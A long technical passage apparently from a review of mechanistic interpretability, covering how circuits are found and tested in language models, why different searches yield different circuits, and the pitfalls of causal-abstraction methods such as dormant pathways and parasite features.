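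Zhang and Wang's framework doesn't identify a natural size for the units. It requires the number of latents to match the number of concepts, but which concepts to count depends on the level of detail the researcher wants to explain. Zhang and Wang also judge latents by what they mean to people rather than by how later layers use them. They accept that a dictionary could meet all five requirements without its latents being the right units for causal explanations, because that also depends on whether the rest of the network uses them.

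## What makes a part of a network a circuit, and is there only one?

A dictionary of latents lists parts but doesn't show which of them work together. Circuit researchers start instead with something a network can do, such as closing a quotation in computer code, and look for a small part of the network that can do it alone. They hope that this part is the mechanism behind the behaviour. But different searches often return different circuits for the same behaviour.

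### Two meanings of "circuit"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The graph's nodes are parts of the network, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. *Query Circuits* (2025) sets out the usual version for transformers, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one node to another if the output of the first feeds into the second. Every head and block adds to the residual stream, so each has an edge to nearly every later node. The graph for the smallest GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges.

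They point out that an earlier definition was finer-grained because its nodes were features. Under that definition, a circuit is a chain of operations on features, such as curve detectors whose outputs combine into a detector for a more complex shape. Many writers mix the two meanings. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), for example, defines circuits first as "features linked by weights" and then as minimal subgraphs that perform a task.

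A network's architecture defines its heads and blocks, so a circuit made of them is a selection from existing parts. A circuit made of features also depends on the method used to find the features. If that method is a sparse autoencoder, training it with a different random seed might produce different features to select from.

### How researchers find a circuit

A search requires four choices, and ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, shows how they fit together.

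1. The task is a set of prompts that call for one behaviour.
2. The metric measures how far the output has moved from the full model's output. ACDC usually uses KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token.
3. The baseline is the value that replaces whatever an edge normally carries. It often comes from a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task needs.
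4. The threshold is the largest change in the metric that the researcher will ignore. ACDC works backwards from the output, ablates one edge at a time, and leaves it out for good if the change is below the threshold.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied ACDC to a copying task in five Pythia models. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C, and must predict D. The corrupted prompt replaces the second A B C with random tokens. In the 410-million-parameter model, the search kept 4.3% of 80,581 edges. The size of a circuit depends largely on the threshold the researcher chooses for keeping an edge. Moving it one step in either direction on the scale tested, a factor of about 2.5, changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three.

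### Three requirements

The best-known circuit is the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand in the smallest GPT-2, before ACDC existed. The task is to finish sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "After Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to". In 99.3% of such sentences, the model gives the unrepeated name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the repeated one. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, three of which matter most. Duplicate-token heads respond to the second "John". S-inhibition heads use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

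Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Let *F*(*C*) be the average difference when only the circuit *C* works normally and every other head has its mean value, and let *F*(*M*) be the average for the full model. They proposed three requirements:

- Circuit faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
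- Completeness: |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small for every subset *K* of the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond alike to damage.
- Minimality: for every node in the circuit, there is some set *K* such that removing the node makes a large difference once *K* is gone.

The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. Every node passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1%. Completeness was harder to establish because 26 heads have 67 million subsets. The circuit did well on random subsets and on whole groups of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst subsets, they found some where the circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. A simpler circuit without two of the seven groups was about as faithful, so faithfulness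 alone could not justify including them.

More recent work often uses cheaper versions of these tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives circuit faithfulness as a ratio,

(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the metric and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Completeness is the same ratio for what remains after ablating the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 for the first and 0 for the second. This replaces millions of tests with one, so a circuit can pass it and still fail the original requirement.

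### When two neurons do the same job

Redundancy can produce several circuits even in a tiny network. Suppose the input is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Neurons h1 and h2 both copy it, and the output is on if at least one of them is on. The table shows how often the output matches the input when we ablate some neurons by setting them to zero or to the value they would take on the opposite input.

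| Neurons left intact | Accuracy, others set to zero | Accuracy, others set to opposite value |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 100% | 100% |
| h1 only | 100% | 50% |
| h2 only | 100% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 0% |

If ablated neurons are set to zero, h1 alone is a perfectly faithful circuit that cannot be any smaller, and so is h2 alone. Ablating just one of them in the full network has no effect, so a search that tests each neuron separately would discard both. A search like ACDC removes the first neuron before testing the second, so it keeps whichever it tests last.

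The circuit that consists only of h1 fails the completeness requirement, because removing h1 from it lowers accuracy to 50%, while removing h1 from the full network leaves accuracy at 100%. Only the pair is complete. It is also minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense, because each neuron matters once the other is gone. The opposite-value baseline also selects the pair, but because only the pair is faithful. The network therefore has two smallest circuits or one, depending on the test.

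GPT-2 contains redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. In GPT-2, too, the order of the search affects which circuit is found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the same task several times, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. With values from corrupted prompts as the baseline, the circuits had 353 edges on average and all shared 174. With zeros as the baseline, they had 2,195 edges on average and all shared only 302.

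### The ablation is part of the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which values to substitute, and whether to substitute them at every token position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

The 87% score for the GPT-2 circuit came from ablating nodes to their means at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially and the median went well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Substituting values from other prompts instead of means lowered the scores, as did ablating at every position. Results also varied widely between prompts, and the average does not show that the circuit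 and model disagree on many of them.

Whether a circuit is defined by its nodes or its edges can greatly affect its measured accuracy. Many studies search for edges but then test the circuit with every outgoing edge of its nodes intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Most of that performance came from edges the search had rejected.

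Other differences reflect what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so by that test the edge belongs to the circuit, but by the test of substituting the value from another input it doesn't, because the substitution changes nothing. Three search algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same type of ablation as the search.

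The same applies to the names task. A circuit found with zero ablation has to include everything the model needs, even the parts that make it output a name at all. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit can leave those parts out. Both circuits can be right, so a claim about "the circuit for a task" is incomplete without naming the baseline.

Passing one test is also weak evidence that a part is a circuit. Many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, who cite 2024 papers by Shi and colleagues and by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. Comparisons with random parts are easier to pass. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a median of 12 neurons was enough for a circuit faithfulness of at least 0.95 on prompts from simple stories, while ablating 11 random neurons had almost no effect on the model's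 prediction. This shows that not just any dozen neurons would do, but a different search might still find another dozen that works equally well.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Counting the circuits that pass a test requires checking every candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this for networks with two inputs, two small hidden layers and one output. Their main example had three neurons in each hidden layer and computed XOR, whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

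They looked for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subgraph with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that made no errors. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. In the algorithm-first search, they started with a logical formula for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that held its intermediate values. They checked each match with interchange interventions, which copy a value from a run on one input into a run on another.

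The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas. Both matched groups of neurons, in 159 ways overall, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique. In another network of the same size, a search of all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length found four that fitted.

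As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between formulas and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. These are underimates, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate, but the decline levelled off after four gates. The last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

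These counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. A perfect circuit didn't have to be minimal, so adding a useless edge to one could create another. Many interpretations also differ only in cases that never arise. In one network, a neuron could be interpreted as either NOT or NOR because the combination of inputs that would distinguish the two gates never occurred. Some of the competing formulas are also closely related, such as "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", which use the same intermediate steps apart from a negation.

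The circuit-first search also tested only whether each circuit worked alone. As the example with h1 and h2 shows, several circuits pass that test wherever there is redundancy, and a completeness requirement would have removed some of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest using a stricter criterion to justify leaving parts out. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

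### Is the multiplicity harmless?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that several valid explanations are no problem if each helps people predict or control the network. A circuit can be incomplete and still useful. Wang and colleagues reasoned that GPT-2 finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, so repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

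Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the reply more directly. They extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using rare tokens for some and common tokens for others. The circuits differed in structure, but edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped on the others, which suggests that the model doesn't handle rare tokens separately. In the four larger models, the edges common to most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits from repeated searches on the same range also differed, with no apparent difference in what they computed.

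Their method might have been unable to detect separate mechanisms, so they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations had already confirmed that the rules used different components, and they detected the difference with the same analysis. This makes the negative result for copying much more convincing. For this task, most of the variety came from the search, and that variety did little harm to predictions.

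Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that were as different as possible, penalising edges that earlier searches had used. For the names task in GPT-2, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges with only 96 in common. Each got every name right with the rest of the graph set to zero, and removing either reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing. Twenty such circuits used 7,382 different edges in total, of which only 11 appeared in all twenty. They conclude that the model has no single privileged mechanism for the task.

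However, their results also give evidence of a common core. Twenty random sets of edges of this size would almost certainly have nothing in common, and the 11 common edges alone achieve more than 90% accuracy. Three of them achieve 86.7%. Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three is indispensable, because removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy above 99%. But removing any two reduces it to about 31%, so, as with h1 and h2, testing parts one at a time understates their importance. Searches that avoided all three edges found good circuits for each of the task's two word orders separately, but not for both together.

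The three edges form a path from the input through the first MLP block and attention head 10.7 to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head normally works against the right answer by lowering the scores of names it attends to. A likely explanation is that, with its other inputs set to zero, the head attends about equally to every word. "John" occurs twice, so its score falls further than that of "Mary", and the model picks "Mary". The path would then solve the task by counting names, which does not appear to be how the full model solves it. A circuit can therefore pass a standard test of faithfulness and still differ from the mechanism the full model uses.

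Some of the multiplicity comes from weak tests, since stricter ones make the circuits more alike. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when the test only required choosing the right name, and 34% when it required reproducing the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

The remaining differences still matter to a developer who wants to remove an ability. Deleting either of Chen and colleagues' first two circuits would break the names task, but the two deletions would remove mostly different edges and could damage different abilities.

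### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP blocks serve many purposes, so some researchers build circuits from features instead. A transcoder is a sparse model like an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents can therefore stand in for the computation of an MLP block, whereas an SAE only describes activations at one point. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can contribute to several later layers. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which show how strongly the active latents influence one another and the output on a particular prompt.

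Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, credit this approach with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models. But they note that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the general connections between latents are so noisy that researchers have to calculate a separate graph for each prompt. They add that such circuits may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's own mechanisms.

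*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) describes a test of ACDC-style ranking, in which researchers ablate one latent at a time. On average, only about 185 latents had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B, and the ranking of the rest was random. Gradient-based methods did better. Most latents may have had no effect because of redundancy, either in the model, which could compute the same thing in several ways, or in the transcoder, which could have several latents for one feature. Ablation alone can't distinguish the two, so an attribution graph is a hypothesis that still needs testing on the network itself.

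### Networks trained with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to divide. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can take part in few computations, and a second circuit has fewer routes through which it could do the same job.

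The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target performance on each, with every other node fixed at its mean. The nodes were individual neurons and channels, which are much smaller units than heads and blocks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with similar overall performance. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

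One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. A neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit's main parts have only 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so there is little room for them to have undiscovered roles.

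A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a circuit faithfulness score, because the prediction concerned inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

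The benefit seems to depend on training with sparse weights. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that removing 70% of an image model's weights after training made its circuits larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparsely trained models have understandable roles of their own, which was not true of the dense models tested.

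These results make the strongest case that a circuit can be a property of the network rather than of the method used to find it, but only for networks built to have such circuits. Even these networks had some redundancy, and Gao and colleagues merged duplicate nodes by hand in a few cases. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

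The researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. They changed the sparse model's node for quotation mark type from double to single, then used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore seems to represent the type of quotation mark in a way that affects its output, but it could use that information through a different and less tidy circuit.

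## Can interventions show that two parts are causally separate?

A part of a network can complete a task on its own and still serve many other tasks, so passing the tests for a circuit doesn't make the part a distinct unit. Under the stricter criterion of causal separability, a part is a unit if researchers can change it without changing other parts, and the change has the effects that changing a single variable should have. For example, changing the part that represents the type of quotation mark should switch the closing mark from double to single and leave the rest of the code unchanged.

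### Necessary, sufficient and specific

*The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to evaluating circuits, borrows its tests from research on brain damage:

- Necessity: ablating the part harms the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: restoring the part, or running it alone, produces the behaviour.
- Specificity: the harm falls on that behaviour and not on everything the network does.
- Double dissociation: ablating one part harms task X but not task Y, and ablating another harms Y but not X.

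Necessity is the easiest property to show, but also the easiest to overstate, because a part can be necessary for a task without carrying it out. For example, everything a language model does after an early layer has to pass through the residual stream at that layer. Ablating the residual stream there harms every task, even though it carries out no particular task. Such a bottleneck can also pass the test of sufficiency, because restoring it restores everything that depends on it.

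Suppose that part A completes sentences with names and part B compares numbers, and that both get their input from part S. Ablating each part in turn gives this pattern:

| Part ablated | Names task | Number task |
|---|---|---|
| A | fails | works |
| B | works | fails |
| S | fails | fails |

A researcher who tested only the names task could not tell A from S. The number task distinguishes them, and the first two rows together show a double dissociation. The guide recommends making such a table for as many circuits and tasks as possible, and criticizes most studies for reporting only how much ablating each circuit harms its own task.

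A double dissociation doesn't show that either part could work alone, since A and B both need S. It also covers only the tasks researchers tested. The code neurons that Armstrong and colleagues found looked specific to code until the tests included mathematics. As a further check, the guide suggests training the model until it loses an ability and seeing whether the supposed part has changed, but researchers rarely do this.

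### Swapping the value of one variable

Ablation can show that a part matters, but not what it holds. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, with particular parts holding the algorithm's variables. Its basic experiment, the interchange intervention, copies a part's state from one run into another.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes (*x* + *y*) + *z*, with one part holding *x* + *y*.

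1. Run the network on the base input, (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on the source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the state of the part. If the proposal is right, this state stands for 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but insert the recorded state. The output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

If the output stays at 6, the rest of the network does not use the part. If it changes to 15, the part probably carries *z* as well.

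One success is weak evidence, though. With these inputs, a part that held *y* + *z* would also give 12, because 1 + 11 = 12, and so would a part that held *x* + *z*. The source (4, 7, 1) separates the three possibilities, since the expected outputs are then 14, 9 and 7. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs where the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's) / (all pairs tested)

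Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition behind this test as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network, and ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition holds if intervening on the network and then translating its states gives the same values as running the algorithm with the matching intervention.

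*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't specify where the network holds each variable. A stronger version, constructive abstraction, assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable and can leave some neurons unassigned.

Even a perfect score under the stronger version doesn't show that a network implements only one algorithm. Suppose three neurons copy *x*, *y* and *z*, and the output is their sum. Swapping the first two neurons together always gives the result expected for *x* + *y*, and swapping the last two always gives the result expected for *y* + *z*. The network therefore implements both (*x* + *y*) + *z* and *x* + (*y* + *z*). Each algorithm divides the network into separate parts, but the first groups the second neuron with the first neuron, while the other groups it with the third. The small networks that Méloux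 and colleagues studied also fitted several formulas.

### Searching for the part

In a trained network, the variable may lie along directions that involve many neurons. Distributed alignment search looks for those directions while leaving the network's own weights fixed:

1. Rotate the layer's state with a learned matrix.
2. Replace a chosen number of the rotated coordinates with their values from the source run.
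3. Rotate back and finish the run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's, and adjust the matrix to reduce the error.

The search has found structure that a search for groups of neurons missed. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that is given two pairs of objects and has to distinguish cases where both pairs match or both differ from cases where only one pair matches. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. No grouping of neurons fitted this algorithm, but a rotation of the layer revealed it.

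However, the search learns from the algorithm's answers. A powerful enough search could learn to produce those answers itself, whatever the network does.

### When the map does the computing

The function that re-describes a layer's state before the swap is an alignment map. A rotation is a simple one, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

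- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different states, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows why this is possible. Suppose a network adds three numbers without ever computing *x* + *y* as a separate step. Every input has its own state, so a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from the state and attach the label "*x* + *y* = 3" to the state for (1, 2, 3). Changing the label to "*x* + *y* = 9" may create a combination that no real input produces. The test can still succeed, because the map can contain the right answer and send this combination to a state on which the network outputs 12.

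Sutter and colleagues compared results using no map, a rotation, and a nonlinear map built from a reversible neural network. They first tested a three-layer network that had learned the matching puzzle. With rotations, the algorithms that compare one or both pairs fitted much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons are harder to reach there. With the nonlinear map, the same algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer. In a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an interchange accuracy above 80%.

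They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the names task. The proposed algorithm first determines which of two orders the names appear in, then uses the order to choose the answer. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learn the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with every model, and the alignment was perfect for untrained ones. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. An untrained network doesn't solve the task, so these results go beyond the theorem, and the map must have supplied most of the ability.

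A third algorithm for the matching puzzle, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

### What would rule out such maps?

Geiger and colleagues accept that the theorem applies to their account. They are inclined to say that a network with such a map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network. They discuss several stricter criteria and concede that restricting the maps requires something beyond a purely interventionist account of causation.

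Researchers usually allow only rotations or other linear maps, on the assumption that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. A swap can't verify this assumption about how networks encode information if the search for the swap already relies on it. Some evidence supports the assumption. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate as the model's own performance improved, while complex maps were accurate from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

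Linear maps can also miss real structure. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences encode each symbol's identity as a vector's direction and its place in the sequence as the vector's magnitude, and no linear map can separate the two. But Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model encodes nonlinearly.

Another option is to require that the map work on inputs unlike those used to find it, since people usually want to use an explanation to predict what a network will do next. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their learned map had low accuracy. The same kind of map had passed on unseen sentences with familiar names, so changing only the sentences was not a demanding enough test. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's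 behaviour on variants of a task. In one variant, the task was still to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, but the currency changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. How much the new inputs should differ from the old ones depends on what the explanation is for.

A theory of representation could narrow the choice further. On the account Geiger and colleagues discuss, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the state can sometimes be wrong. The last condition is hard to express in terms of interventions. Suppose a network handles the matching puzzle correctly except for one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, so nothing counts as an error. The network misrepresents the faces only if one prefers the simpler algorithm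 without the exception, even though it fits less well.

### Effects that the network doesn't normally produce

Rotations can mislead as well. In Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the smallest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden neurons:

hidden state = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The signal travels through h3. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so swapping either neuron alone does not change the output.

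With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, a swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The same output would result if the direction carried the input to the output. However, the swap works by using the difference in h1 between the two inputs to activate h2, which is inactive in every normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

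They found the same effect in GPT-2 on the names task. They swapped states between sentences that introduced the two names in opposite orders, so a successful swap should make the model favour the wrong name. The table shows how far its preference for the right name fell (100% means the preference disappeared on average) and how often its answer changed.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
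|---|---|---|
| Whole state of an MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions cut the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, although that part had no effect alone. Makelov and colleagues recommend comparing the effect with and without this part to check for dormant pathways. They argue that the direction in the residual stream, by contrast, reflects how GPT-2 does the task.

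Researchers still dispute whether the MLP result is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the three-neuron network, because rotating the hidden layer can turn the misleading direction into the ordinary path without changing the function. Their case for GPT-2 is stronger because a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream, but this argument relies on treating the boundaries between the architecture's components as real. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions isn't a fault in itself.

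### When a part does more than the whole

In GPT-2's MLP block, swapping one direction had a much larger effect than swapping the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this can happen in *Whose Effect Is It?* by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together have an opposing effect.

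Swapping the three-neuron network's whole hidden state raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0) adds 4, swapping along (1, −1, 0) subtracts 4, and swapping h3 adds 4. Because the network is linear, these three effects sum exactly to the total change of 4. The first two effects cancel in any normal run, but a search that tests one direction at a time can find the first without the second.

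Such excesses are common in published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger change in the output. Training the search to match the effect of changing the whole input removed most of the excess at the last state before the output, across fourteen models. Researchers had previously taken larger effects as a sign that the method isolates variables better.

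A learned direction that has a larger effect than swapping the whole state isn't necessarily an illusion. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also had a larger effect (140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state). But the size of a learned effect is not very informative without comparing it to the effect of swapping the whole state, which involves no learning.

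### Linking two unrelated directions

A swap can mislead without activating a normally inactive pathway. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, where h1 holds *x* + *y* and h2 holds *x* + *y* + *z*, and the output copies h2 and ignores h1. A linear map can describe the hidden state by h1 and the difference h2 − h1, which equals *z*. Swapping h1 while holding the difference fixed changes h2 by the same amount, and so changes the output. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the swap changes the hidden state from (3, 6) to (9, 12) and the output from 6 to 12.

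This swap gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. But deleting h1 would change nothing, because the network never uses the sum that h1 holds.

Sutter and colleagues call the result of such a swap a parasite feature. It links one direction that separates the inputs to another that controls the output, although the network doesn't connect them. They prove that a linear map can create such a link whenever the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups along one direction and moving far enough along another switches the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

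To show this in a real model, they chose a rule that English doesn't have: male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). Pythia 1B doesn't follow this rule. They applied a rotation, then a linear map on just two coordinates, and swapped one of those coordinates. The swap made the model's choice between singular and plural verbs depend strongly on the subject's gender. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

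Nobody would believe that a model follows this rule, so a false positive does little harm. The second case is more worrying because a published benchmark treats its variable, the carried digit in addition, as plausible inside language models. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Swapping in the state from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations can't find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map can.

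Removing the two dimensions that the map had found reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that the model doesn't depend on them. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence, though not proof, because models can compensate for damage, as Sutter and colleagues note. The geometry supports the same conclusion. For the carried digit and the invented rule, the direction that separates the inputs was at right angles to the one that controls the output, whereas the two lined up for real subject-verb agreement.

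Passing an interchange test is better evidence if ablating the same part also does damage. If the swap works but ablation has no effect, the network may have a backup, or the swap may have created a connection that the network doesn't otherwise use.

### What makes a unit monosemantic?

Researchers often call a unit monosemantic if it carries a single meaning, in contrast to a polysemantic one. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists five criteria in current use:

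- The unit responds to a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects one concept.
- A short description captures its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- No one can split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The paper argues that some criteria provide inconclusive evidence that a unit has one meaning, while others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Only two conditions define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

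This means a good description isn't enough to make a latent monosemantic. Zhang and Wang make a similar point about their own test, which checks whether a description predicts how strongly a latent responds to new examples. They count success as relevant evidence, but not proof, that the latent stands for one concept.

Under the second condition, whether to split two parts or treat them as one unit depends on the question being asked. In the network whose three neurons copy *x*, *y* and *z*, the first two neurons together hold *x* + *y*. Splitting them doesn't help someone explain the output as (*x* + *y*) + *z*, but it does help someone who wants to know what happens when *x* alone changes. The position paper's definition allows both answers, as long as the researcher states the grain.

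The first condition is harder to apply than it looks. The carried digit in Llama passed a standard test for a causal variable, but the ablation and the geometry suggest that the model doesn't use it. A causal definition improves on descriptions only if researchers can distinguish variables the model uses from those a search has constructed.

### What an intervention licenses

Joshi and colleagues propose matching claims to evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of observations, interventions and counterfactuals. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

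If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because the activations and the refusal could both depend on something earlier. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening on that layer has a causal effect on refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the layer contains the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model.

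A counterfactual claim concerns a particular case, such as whether a prompt that got past the model's safeguards would have failed if one activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues say that such claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, since a researcher can usually rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmful, are harder to test because the researcher must know which change to the activations corresponds to that representation.

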